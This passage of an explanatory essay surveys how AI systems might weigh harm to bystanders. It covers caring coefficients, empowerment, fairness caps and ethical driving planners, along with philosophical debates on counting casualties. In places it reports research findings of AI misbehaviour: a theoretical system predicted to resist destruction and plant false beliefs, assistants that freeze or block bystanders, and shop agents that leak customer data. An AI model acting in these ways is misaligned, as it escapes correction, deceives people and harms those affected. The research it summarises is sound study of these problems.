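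One practical reason for this answer is that an agent penalised for every loss it failed to prevent would have a reason to take the diner's sushi. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on penalties in the training of agents, likewise recommends penalising agents only for what they do. If inaction carries no penalty, something else must motivate the agent to act. In the paper's experiments, agents trained on a penalty alone completed no tasks in any run. On this view, the goal should give the robot its reason to close the valve, and a designer who cares about the neighbours should make the reward fall with every time step the leak continues.

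Comparing an action with doing nothing at that moment works less well when the system is already in control of something dangerous. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it. Lindner and colleagues add that the inaction baseline can fail in the same way if the system takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

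A better default for the car would be to follow the road, but that works only for driving. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default policy for each task, although this takes time and is not always feasible. In the discussion of Vika's essay, Turner proposed training a simple policy that represents what should normally happen and using it in place of inaction.

An impact measure can also compare the outcome with what would have happened if the system had been absent, instead of idle, as Armstrong and Levinstein originally proposed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar standard, under which an agent's performance is detrimental if the outcome is worse, by its designer's preferences, than it would have been had nobody deployed the agent.

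The difference matters when people rely on the system. Suppose a factory has replaced its night guard with the robot. If the robot ignores the leak, it has no impact compared with an idle robot, but a large impact compared with never having bought the robot, because the guard would have closed the valve. If there was never a guard and nobody else would have closed the valve, neither comparison gives the robot a reason to act, so the neighbours' safety has to be part of its reward.

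## Penalties that count bystanders directly

A designer can make neighbours' safety part of a robot's reward by adding a term for how well the neighbours fare. Closing a leaking gas valve then increases the reward. The designer has to estimate how each action affects other people and decide how much weight to give each person.

### Rewarding a system for how others fare

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed an objective of this kind for reinforcement learning. The system earns its ordinary reward as it works, multiplied by a weight α₁. When it finishes in a state s, it also receives

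γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s)

Each V is a *value function*, which gives the total reward someone can expect from each state onwards, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called *caring coefficients*. The system ignores everyone else's reward if α₂ is 0 and works only for others if α₁ is 0. The designer can include one V for each neighbour or several possible Vs for a single neighbour.

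If every V is the system's own value function and there is no discounting, this is the simplest version of the future-tasks reward. Using other people's value functions fixes the problem of the tall robot that leaves a tool on a high shelf, because shorter people's prospects get worse when they can't reach the tool.

In the main experiment, two agents in a simulated workshop each have to make a box and leave. Each needs wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory, and loses 1 point per step. They work at the same time, so the first agent receives α₂ times the second agent's reward at every step instead of a single reward at the end. The second agent follows a fixed routine.

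| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits while the second agent uses the key | −33 | −25 | −58 |

By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 point and saves the second agent 90, so it does this once the weight α₂ exceeds 1/90. Waiting for the second agent to finish moves 8 points from the first agent to the second, so the first agent waits only if α₂ exceeds 1. A weight just above 1/90 therefore secures the whole improvement in the agents' total. In a version where the agents took turns, a high weight made the first agent carry extra wood to the factory, although the second could have fetched it with no more effort.

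Giving each person a separate weight can produce stranger results. In another example, Alice loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through her flower garden, which is on the shortest path to an exit. With a weight of 0 on Alice, the system walks through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it goes around. With a weight of 10, it loses 50 points to build a fence, because the next person, Bob, would otherwise trample the flowers. The fence forces Bob to take the longer path too.

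The designer can also replace the average over value functions with the worst case, or count losses to others but not gains. In one example, the system plays with a doll and then leaves it for six other agents. It leaves the doll near most of them if the penalty uses the average, and minimises the distance to whoever is furthest away if the penalty uses the worst case. If only losses count, it puts the doll back where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for one agent. But this last version doesn't reward improving anyone's prospects, so the robot would again have no reason to close a valve that was already leaking when it arrived.

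A lump sum at the end can also distort timing. If the system expects the sum to be negative, it may gain by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if every step carries a penalty, there is no discounting, and finishing is always possible. The lump sum also counts only what people can still gain after the task ends. If people act while the system works, the system could raise the sum by keeping a diner's sushi from her until the task is over. Adding other people's rewards as they occur, as in the workshop experiment, avoids this second problem.

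### Putting the system in the other's place

The formula requires other people's value functions, which a designer rarely has. Alamdari and colleagues suggest learning them by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but did not attempt it. Two years earlier, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had tried a shortcut in which the robot applies its own values to everyone. The program swaps the robot's position with the other's and calculates how much reward the robot could expect there. It then scores an action roughly as

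β × own value + (1 − β) × value after swapping places

where β is the robot's "selfishness". At 1, this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

In one test, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. In a collision, whichever was above or to the right injures the other. The robot earns 1 point for each step it stays uninjured, up to 500 steps. More selfish robots learned to survive sooner because they injured the cat more often, which removed the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots took longer but eventually learned to survive without hurting the cat.

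In a second test, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. The first battery each one picks up is worth 1 point, and each further one is worth 0.1 less than the one before. If one of them takes all nine, they earn 5.4 points, whereas a split of five and four earns 7.4 in total. The shares were most equal when β was 0.5. When β was 0.25, the robot took less than the human.

The shortcut fails when others' needs differ from the robot's. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat would not. The robot also learns only about harms it can suffer itself, so if boiling water does not damage it, it has no reason to keep a kettle away from a child. The researchers programmed the swap by hand and gave the robot the cat's position even when the cat was out of sight.

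A successor from January 2025, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, replaces the robot's own goals with random ones, as attainable utility preservation does, and uses them to measure prospects. The agent's reward is proportional to

task reward − α × loss of its own prospects + β × change in the other's prospects

It calculates the other's prospects by applying its own estimates to the other's position.

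The tests are based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen into it. An agent must reach a goal in a small grid containing vats, which it can smash. If it steps into a vat, it is stuck for the rest of the attempt, so it learns that being in a vat is bad for almost any goal. The table shows results from two layouts, one where nobody is trapped and one where a rescue requires a detour.

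| Terms in the reward | Vats left intact, nobody trapped | People rescued, detour needed |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 4% | 0% |
| Task and own prospects | 99.5% | 0% |
| Task and other's prospects | 1% | 99.8% |
| All three | 99% | 99.8% |

Empathic deep Q-learning rescued people from vats mainly when they were close to the agent's route. Penalising an agent for losing its own options made it leave people in the vats, and adding the trapped person's prospects to the reward corrected this. The combined reward worked less well with several vats. In one layout with nobody trapped, only 67% of the vats survived, compared with 50% for the task reward alone. In another, where one vat held a person, the penalty spared no additional vats. The method still depends on the agent being able to fall into the same trap as the person.

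### Empowerment

A designer who does not know what bystanders want can try to protect their ability to get whatever they want. *Empowerment* measures this ability as the information that a person's actions carry about future states:

empowerment = I(actions; state T steps later)

Here I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Empowerment is high when each action leads to a different state, because an observer can then work out the action from the result, and it is zero when all actions lead to the same state. The standard definition takes the highest value over all ways of choosing actions, but to save computation, programs often assume that actions are chosen at random.

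Suppose a shopper stands where four aisles meet and picks one at random. Each choice takes her somewhere different, so her empowerment over one step is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a robot blocks two of the aisles, two of her choices leave her where she is, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If the robot pins her against a shelf, it falls to 0. A crowd that pushes her in random directions would also lower it, even with every aisle open.

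*AvE* (2020) uses this idea to assist people without inferring their goals, for example by opening doors they might want to use. The paper includes a test with real users. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant fills in predictable text and leaves the important design decisions to the user.

Both methods aim to help one person. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) instead rewarded a robot for the empowerment of the pedestrians around it. Three-quarters of the weight was on their empowerment, and the rest on the robot reaching its destination without colliding or coming uncomfortably close to anyone. The table gives average travel times in a simulation with five pedestrians.

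| Robot | Pedestrians' time | Robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for its own safe arrival | 10.7 s | 10.6 s |
| Also rewarded for pedestrians' empowerment | 9.1 s | 10.9 s |
| Invisible to pedestrians | 9.1 s | 11.5 s |

The first robot had learned that people would get out of its way. The second delayed pedestrians no more than an invisible robot would, and lost only 0.3 seconds itself. In one crowd, it stopped and let three people pass, although it had no rule requiring it to wait. Thirty volunteers, each steering one pedestrian in the simulator, gave it the highest rating for social behaviour. The other pedestrians were controlled by a standard collision-avoidance rule, so real crowds may respond differently.

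### When helping one person traps another

Van der Heiden's robot had no user to favour, but a robot that helps a nurse on a ward full of patients may reduce the patients' empowerment when it increases the nurse's. Yang and colleagues studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

They add up a bystander's expected empowerment over time, with later steps discounted. An assistant *disempowers* the bystander if this total is lower with it than with a reference assistant:

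loss = total with the reference assistant − total with the actual assistant > 0

The theorem concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be the discounted number of extra times the assistant takes such actions compared with the reference assistant, and let ε be the most empowerment that all other differences between the two assistants give back to the bystander. The bystander then loses at least ηδ − ε. For example, if the discounted excess is 10, each action takes 0.3 bits from the bystander, and the other differences give back at most 1 bit, the bystander loses at least 2 bits.

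The theorem is nearly trivial, and a designer would rarely know ε in advance. But it shows that disempowerment depends on the assistant's choices as well as the layout, so two assistants in the same room can affect the same bystander very differently.

To test this, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on five-by-five grids, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal. They don't compete, because each earns a separate reward and both can stand on the same goal square. The user starts in a spot that boxes can block, so the assistant has something to do. One assistant maximised the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it. Neither received a reward for the bystander's empowerment. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

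| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Greater ability did not always make the assistant worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to get in the bystander's way. The two objectives gave similar results for the assistants that had to stand beside a box, but significantly different results for the two more capable ones.

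The cause of the harm varied. Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the run. Others built a narrow passage and stood in it. Some assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever it tried to move near the user.

Yang and colleagues think the goal-pursuing assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress, and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because it forecast the bystander's movements as random. If that is right, the low figure of 27% may be due as much to this simplification as to the objective. An assistant that better predicted where the bystander was going might find that freezing it helped the user.

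### Compared with a random assistant

These experiments measured disempowerment against a reference assistant that chose its actions at random, which affects what counts as disempowerment. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant leaves the box there because the user's goal never appears in that corner. The random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, so the trained one counts as disempowering the bystander, even though the bystander would also have stayed in the corner with no assistant.

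The opposite can happen when the assistant can freeze people. If the random assistant sometimes freezes the bystander, the baseline is lower, and a trained assistant can match it while still doing some harm. The percentages in different rows of the table are therefore not strictly comparable. Testing against an idle assistant as well would help separate harm the assistant caused from help it failed to give.

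### Counting both people

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used a separate set of 110 layouts, in which each person had to collect a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander's reward rose and the user's fell.

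The user's loss is not necessarily a fault, since some of the reward had come from making the bystander worse off. But the test weighted both people equally, and a smaller weight on the bystander might have protected them with less loss to the user. In the workshop experiment, a weight just above 1/90 was enough to make the first agent return the key.

An equal-weight sum also allows one person's gain to pay for another's total loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that limits such trades. They also object that the usual definition of empowerment is not about reaching goals and ignores people's mistakes. With their preferred setting, a person's power is

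power = log₂ Σ (chance of reaching each possible goal)²

where success counts for less the longer it takes. Someone who can reach any of four goals immediately and with certainty has 2 bits. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, she has 0 bits. They then combine people's power as

total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

The number ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula protects whoever has least. With ξ at 1, two people with 1 bit each give a total of 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, the total is negative however much the other gains. With ξ at 2, even unlimited gains for three other people cannot make up for one person's drop from 1 bit to 0. In a plain sum, a gain of more than 1 bit for one other person would outweigh the loss.

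This proposal is theoretical, and some of its predicted effects are unwelcome. Heitzig and Potham expect such a system to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions, but also to resist being destroyed if people depend on it. The system might also give people false beliefs about each other if that would help them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

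### Whose welfare counts

Who gets hurt can depend on which formula the system uses. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) describe a robot chef in a shared student kitchen, where some students have severe allergies. Suppose a dish with nuts would be worth 1 point to each of nine students but would leave traces that would take 5 points from a tenth student. Adding up the points gives a net gain of 4, which favours cooking the dish, but a rule based only on whoever would be worst off would forbid it. They also suggest giving more weight to people with lower expected welfare, or letting the members of a group vote on a shared value function.

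People report losses on different scales, and weights do not fix this. If Alice reports a loss of 20 points for her flowers and a neighbour reports 2,000 for his, the system cannot tell whether he minds more or just uses bigger numbers. Heitzig and Potham reduce this problem by scoring every goal between 0 and 1, but getting into a broom cupboard then counts as much as getting to a hospital unless the list of goals distinguishes them. They also expect disputes over who counts as human. *Be Considerate* includes even rivers and the climate among the "others", and somebody would have to write their value functions.

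Developers of language models often describe the balance in words instead. In guidance for its model Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. Such codes work more like a cap than a penalty weight. Anthropic also lists factors to consider, including how many people a harm affects, whether Claude causes it directly, and whether the person affected consented, and warns against assuming that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe.

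An agent can weigh a bystander's interests only if it knows that the bystander is not the user. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested LLM shop assistants when a customer search matched two people. When the wrong customer came first, agents changed that person's account and leaked their data. Showing the agents every match reduced both problems, but even a partly hidden list revealed the other customer's street. A better search asked for the user's street and checked it on the server. This made both harms impossible if the user was truthful, and agents completed almost as many tasks as they did with a single match. Someone who knew another customer's street could still access that customer's account, so a real shop would also need to verify identity.

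### Beyond small grids

Most of these results come from grids in which a program can list everyone's possible moves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real places involve continuous movement, hidden information and longer interactions, and that calculating empowerment there will require approximations. Counting both people also requires knowing what each bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd. The bystanders in their tests never adapted, but a patient who is repeatedly blocked by a robot may complain, take another corridor or switch the robot off.

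The pedestrian simulation used continuous space, but it measured delays rather than injuries. An injury can also leave a person's empowerment unchanged if it doesn't limit her options. A shopper with a painful burn on her arm may still be able to walk down all four aisles, so her score in the earlier example would remain 2 bits. A designer who wants a robot to avoid burning her has to penalize burns separately in the reward.

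## Whether the fewest casualties is the right aim

A designer who penalises every injury and then adds up the penalties has accepted a particular aim. If two plans serve the goal equally well, the better one is the one with fewer expected casualties. The argument for this aim has four premises:

1. An injury is equally bad whoever suffers it.
2. Injuries to different people add up, so five deaths are worse than one.
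3. A possible injury counts in proportion to its probability.
4. Only outcomes matter in the choice between plans. It makes no difference how the harm comes about or who bears it.

The argument is attractive because it gives nobody special treatment. Its critics mostly deny that injuries to different people can be added together or that only outcomes matter. The argument also depends on the assumption that the system should carry out one of the plans.

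### Do the numbers count?

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) argued that injuries to different people do not add up, just as many people's headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. He imagined having a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who each need a fifth. If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anyone. If someone told him that five deaths would be worse than his own, he could reasonably ask, "Worse for whom?", since none of the five would lose more than he would.

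Taurek would therefore flip a coin, which gives all six people an equal chance, and he would do the same with fifty people on one side. In a fire, he would save five valuable objects rather than one because their value to him adds up, but he refused to think of people in that way.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David may keep the drug because he may favour himself, and that this permission does not extend to an outsider. Most people think a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but few think a third person, who loses nothing either way, may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Taurek accepted that the third person may do this. Parfit's reply applies especially to a drone or a car with nobody inside, since it has no life of its own to favour.

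Parfit also saw no mystery in adding up suffering. Someone can sensibly judge that fifty headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, and if more people are in pain, there is more pain. He thought that saving the larger group does show equal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He granted that a coin toss has some merit, but thought the extra lives outweighed it. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* suggests that a toss might still be better when the groups are almost the same size, such as 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 people.

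None of this will persuade someone who denies that more deaths are worse. *Save the Five* therefore starts from a premise Taurek's followers could accept, that we ought to raise one person's chance of survival when doing so doesn't change anyone else's. Suppose a die roll has sent one of six people to a small island and the other five to a big one. A rescuer with one ship doesn't know who is where.

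The rescuer can arrange for Alex, one of the six, to survive only if his number came up, which gives him a 1 in 6 chance, or only if it did not, which gives him a 5 in 6 chance. The rescuer should obviously choose the better chance. Making the same choice for all six means sending the ship to the big island. Any other combination of choices gives at least one person a 1 in 6 chance when they could have had a 5 in 6 chance without lowering anyone else's.

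A follower of Taurek can answer that the duty to save the five no longer holds once the rescuer knows who is on the small island. But it is hard to say what the rescuer would have to learn. A name, a photograph or an identity number seems too trivial to cancel that duty. If the rescuer must know each person's life well, Taurek's view no longer applies to strangers, and nearly everyone a drone flies over is a stranger.

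The argument is weaker for a policy that repeatedly exposes the same people to risk. Taurek himself accepted that people might agree in advance to save the larger number if none knew where they would be in an emergency, because the policy would give each person the best chance. But if most islanders live in the north and a few in the south, the southerners already know that a rescue ship with this policy will go north, so they have no reason to think the policy serves them equally.

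### Lowering a risk and moving it

In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think diverting it is permissible. In a variant, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path, and most people think that is wrong. In both cases one person dies instead of five, so a rule based only on the number of deaths gives the same answer for both.

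The *doctrine of double effect* allows an agent, in some circumstances, to cause harm as a foreseen side effect, but generally not as an end or as a means to one. In Warren Quinn's version, from *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), harming people is harder to justify when the agent deliberately involves them in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose.

Quinn's version suggests a rough test for a machine's plan, which is whether the plan would still work if the person were removed from the model. Diverting the trolley works even better if nobody is on the side track, but the footbridge plan fails if nobody is on the bridge, because it uses that person's body to stop the trolley. A security robot's plan to take cover behind a visitor would also fail the test, even if it had the fewest expected casualties.

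Even harm that is only a side effect can fall on people in an objectionable way. In *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, Burri (2015) studied a real case. In June 1944 the German army began firing V-weapons, an early kind of guided missile, at London. They were probably aimed at Charing Cross, in the centre, but on average they fell about four miles short, around Dulwich in the south-east. To correct the aim, German engineers relied on their spies in London, many of whom were by then working for the British.

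Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, a senior official in charge of home defence, proposed that these double agents report real hits selected to make the missiles seem to be overshooting. The Germans would then shorten the range, and more missiles would fall on less built-up areas. A government report estimated that moving the average point of impact six miles further south-east would prevent 1,600 deaths a month, while letting it move to Charing Cross would cause an additional 500 deaths a month.

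The War Cabinet refused because ministers felt that if the public learned they had authorised heavier bombing of parts of South London, "their position would be indefensible". They asked the deception staff to confuse the enemy instead.

Philosophers have tried to explain the refusal by the difference between acting and letting things happen. Burri rejects this because the agents would have needed detailed instructions under either policy. The ministers were like someone who must press one of two buttons, one sending the trolley towards five people and the other towards one. A drone that has to choose between two routes is in the same position, unless it also has the option of not flying at all.

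Double effect does not explain the refusal either. Supporters of Stewart's plan did not need the redirected missiles to kill anyone, and would have been delighted if they had all landed in empty fields. The plan did need some real hits in central and north-west London for the agents to report, so it would fail a crude version of the removal test. But each of those missiles would have fallen before an agent reported it, and the reports were meant to keep other missiles away.

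Burri's own explanation is that a government owes protection equally to all its citizens, and redirection would have singled out one group to suffer the worst of the attack. She contrasts it with the barrage balloons and anti-aircraft guns that stopped missiles over the countryside. These also moved risk away from Londoners, but the country people who took on a share of it still faced much less danger than Londoners did. Redirection would have shifted most of the danger onto the people south-east of Dulwich.

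Burri nevertheless thinks the ministers gave equality too much weight. *London under attack* (Burri, 2016) points out that confusing the enemy would only have made it hard to predict who would suffer most, without protecting everyone equally, and might have led to many more deaths. In the thesis she adds that the government should have combined redirection with a credible commitment to end the bombing quickly. The deception staff may have gone ahead with redirection anyway, since the average point of impact of the first type of missile ended up in Beckenham, about eight miles south-east of Charing Cross.

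### The lowest total or a limit for each person

The same conflict can arise on an ordinary delivery route. Suppose a drone makes 1,000 flights a year and can pass over either a farm where four people live or a suburb of 10,000. Each flight over the farm gives each of the four a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of injury. Each flight over the suburb gives each resident a 1 in 1,000,000,000 chance.

| Flights over the farm | Flights over the suburb | Yearly risk to each person at the farm | Yearly risk to each person in the suburb | Expected casualties a year |
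|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | None | 0.004 |
| 10 | 990 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0099 |
| 0 | 1,000 | None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

To minimize expected casualties, the operator must send every flight over the farm, so each person there bears a thousand times the risk that a suburban resident would otherwise have borne. In Burri's terms, the burden is not shared. If the operator limits each person's yearly risk to 1 in 100,000, only ten flights may cross the farm. That limit adds about one expected casualty every 170 years.

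The answer changes if the four people are hikers, with a different four on the path each time. Each hiker is exposed only once, so each bears a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, and nobody is singled out. The argument of *Save the Five* then supports choosing the lowest total. To apply a limit of this kind, a planner needs a record of whether it keeps exposing the same people, which a head count does not provide.

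Limiting each person's risk is not enough. If a million people each bear a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, everyone is within the limit and ten people a year are still hurt. It makes more sense to discard the plans that put too much risk on any one person, then choose the remaining plan with the lowest total risk. The cap on expected casualties discussed earlier is different because it limits only the total, so all of the risk could fall on one household.

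### A planner that weighs fairness

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built several of these ideas into software for self-driving cars. At each time step, the program generates many possible trajectories, estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user, and picks one. Risk is the probability of a collision times the harm it would do:

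risk = p × H, where H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the chance of a serious injury, from 0 to 1. Δv is the change in the road user's speed caused by the crash, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age, sex and other personal characteristics.

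For a road user A hit by B,

Δv = (mass of B / combined mass) × relative speed

If a car of 1,425 kg hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. The same collision can therefore be almost harmless to one side and very dangerous to the other. Each road user's risk for a trajectory is the highest value that p × H reaches along it.

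The program combines four principles in a weighted sum:

- The *Bayes principle* lowers the average risk over all road users.
- The *equality principle* lowers the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The *maximin principle* lowers the worst harm that could happen to anyone, however improbable.
- The *responsibility principle* gives less weight to the risk of those who created it, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, but never no weight at all.

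A fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk. The car must not overtake a group of cyclists if overtaking would exceed that maximum and it could stay behind them.

These principles can conflict. Suppose the choice of trajectory affects only a passenger and a cyclist, and the worst possible injury is the same on every trajectory. The risks in the table are invented and are in units of 1 in 10,000, and average risk and equality have equal weight.

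| Trajectory | Passenger | Cyclist | Average | Difference | Score (lowest is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A has the lowest average risk. With the equality principle added, the program chooses B, which lowers the cyclist's risk but raises the passenger's by more. Many people would accept that. But if a parked lorry blocks B, the program chooses C over A, although C quadruples the passenger's risk without reducing the cyclist's. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. A designer can prevent it by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk, because raising one person's risk without lowering anyone else's then always worsens the combined score.

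Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with the principles weighted equally. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Judging by the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less.

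The simulated accidents gave weaker support, because the total harm to other road users was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The tests also left out the responsibility principle, because the other vehicles and pedestrians followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car. That principle may be the hardest to apply fairly. As the researchers acknowledge, a car can rarely tell whether a pedestrian who runs into the road is careless or fleeing for her life.

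*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) applies the harm formula and the Bayes, equality and maximin principles to a car that learns by trial and error. The car is rewarded only for ordinary driving, while training keeps the expected total of the ethical score below a limit. Dangerous moments are rare in traffic recordings, so the program replays them more often during training. Li and Okhrin report that the car drove well and had lower ethical risk than under the comparison methods. Because the limit applies to the combined score, it doesn't guarantee protection for any individual cyclist.

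Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the original planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through a driver's blind spot may predict that driver's path very well, while the driver does not know the car is there. Their method therefore calculates two risks for each possible collision, one from each side's point of view, and lets the car minimise the risk as estimated from its own side, from the other road users' side, or both.

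In 683 simulated scenarios, a car that minimised both its own risk and the risk to others reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with a car that minimised only its own. Its own risk was 7.5% to 8.7% higher. A car that considered only other people's risk produced the highest total risk, because it put itself in much more danger without consistently making the others safer.

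These results favour counting everyone, including the passenger. But the researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car, because there are almost no good models of this. The other vehicles again did not react. The combined measure is a total with no term for fairness, so it could not be used to identify a case like the farm.

### Necessity and proportionality

All these methods compare ways of doing something. Ethicists who write about self-defence and war treat whether to do it at all as a separate question. They set two requirements, and a plan can meet either one without meeting the other. *Necessity* requires that no less harmful way to the same end was available without an unreasonable burden. *Proportionality* requires that the harm not be too great for the end it serves.

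Suppose a guard robot can stop an intruder in two ways. Method A succeeds 99% of the time and has a 10% chance of injuring a bystander. Method B succeeds 97% of the time and has a 1% chance of injuring one. If the intruder is about to kill several people, either method may be proportionate, but A is probably unnecessary. If the intruder is stealing a bicycle, B is the less harmful method but is still disproportionate, because a bicycle is not worth a 1% chance of injuring a bystander.

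Seth Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) analysed necessity as a question of whether extra protection justifies extra harm, so the least harmful method is not always required. For example, choosing method A over method B might give the victims two percentage points more protection but add nine points of risk to a bystander. That would not be justified if one life were at stake on each side, but it might be if the attacker would kill twenty people. The comparison uses what the agent could know when it chose, so the actual result does not change the verdict.

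Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), thought that the doctrine of double effect required too little of soldiers. The traditional doctrine lets them carry out an attack that they foresee will kill civilians, as long as they do not intend those deaths and the military aim is important enough. Walzer added that they must also try to reduce the deaths and accept risk to themselves in doing so. He described soldiers in the First World War who shouted into cellars before throwing in grenades, in case civilians were hiding there. The warning gave any enemy soldiers inside a chance to shoot first.

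Walzer's demand that soldiers accept risk to spare civilians is easier to meet when a machine has no crew. A pilot risks her life when she flies low to get a clear view of a target, while an operator who sends a drone low risks losing the drone. The usual excuse for leaving danger with civilians, that a soldier would otherwise have to bear it, is then much weaker. The remaining objections are the price of the machine and the chance that the mission fails, and failure matters if other people's lives depend on the mission.

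### When the goal is the problem

Of the four drone flights in the first example, the river route at 21:00 is the least harmful whether the drone carries blood samples or a burglar's tools. Nothing in the ranking indicates that the drone should not fly with the tools. The count of harm to bystanders also leaves out the losses of the people the burglar robs, because they are his targets and not bystanders.

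A designer can add a fifth plan, staying on the ground, which achieves none of the goal's value and causes no casualties. Under the weighted rule, the drone then flies only if the goal is worth more than the weighted harm, so it can refuse a minor errand when even its best plan does too much damage. But the burglar would value his own delivery highly, so somebody other than the user has to judge what the goal is worth. That judgement has to include the harm the goal does to its targets.

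The trajectory planner has no such option. If every trajectory exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, it chooses the one with the best risk score, regardless of speed and comfort. That is sensible once the car is moving, because it has to follow some trajectory. But the planner doesn't decide whether the car should have set out at all, for example to fetch a pizza in a snowstorm. Software agents can stop more easily, but those that Liu and colleagues tested often carried on when they should have refused or asked.

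Defenders of harm reduction can answer that it is worthwhile even when the goal is bad. A burglar who waits until the family is out still does wrong, but he avoids a confrontation that could frighten or hurt them. People who are spared an injury have the same reason to be glad, whatever goal the injury would have served. People also disagree about which goals are bad, especially in war, but they can agree to limit the damage without settling who is right. The laws of war rely on this by holding both sides to the same rules.

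This is a good reason to reduce harm, but it does not justify going ahead. A burglary is less harmful in an empty house, but the burglar still should not commit it. Lower harm can also make a bad project easier to approve. If a new method cuts the expected casualties of each attack by 90% and commanders then order fifteen times as many attacks, the total rises by half. Measuring only casualties per attack would miss this increase, so an assessment also has to count the attacks.

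## Armed attack and the duty to take precautions

In an armed conflict, an attacker has a legal duty to choose the less harmful time and method where feasible. The duty is part of international humanitarian law, which limits how parties fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. The duty comes mainly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The bystanders it protects are civilians, who lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

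*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* explains how the rules apply to new weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes this law, first published the position paper in October 2025 and reissued it in March 2026. In the ICRC's view, the rules below are also customary law, so they bind even states that never ratified the Protocol, such as the United States.

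### Articles 51 and 57

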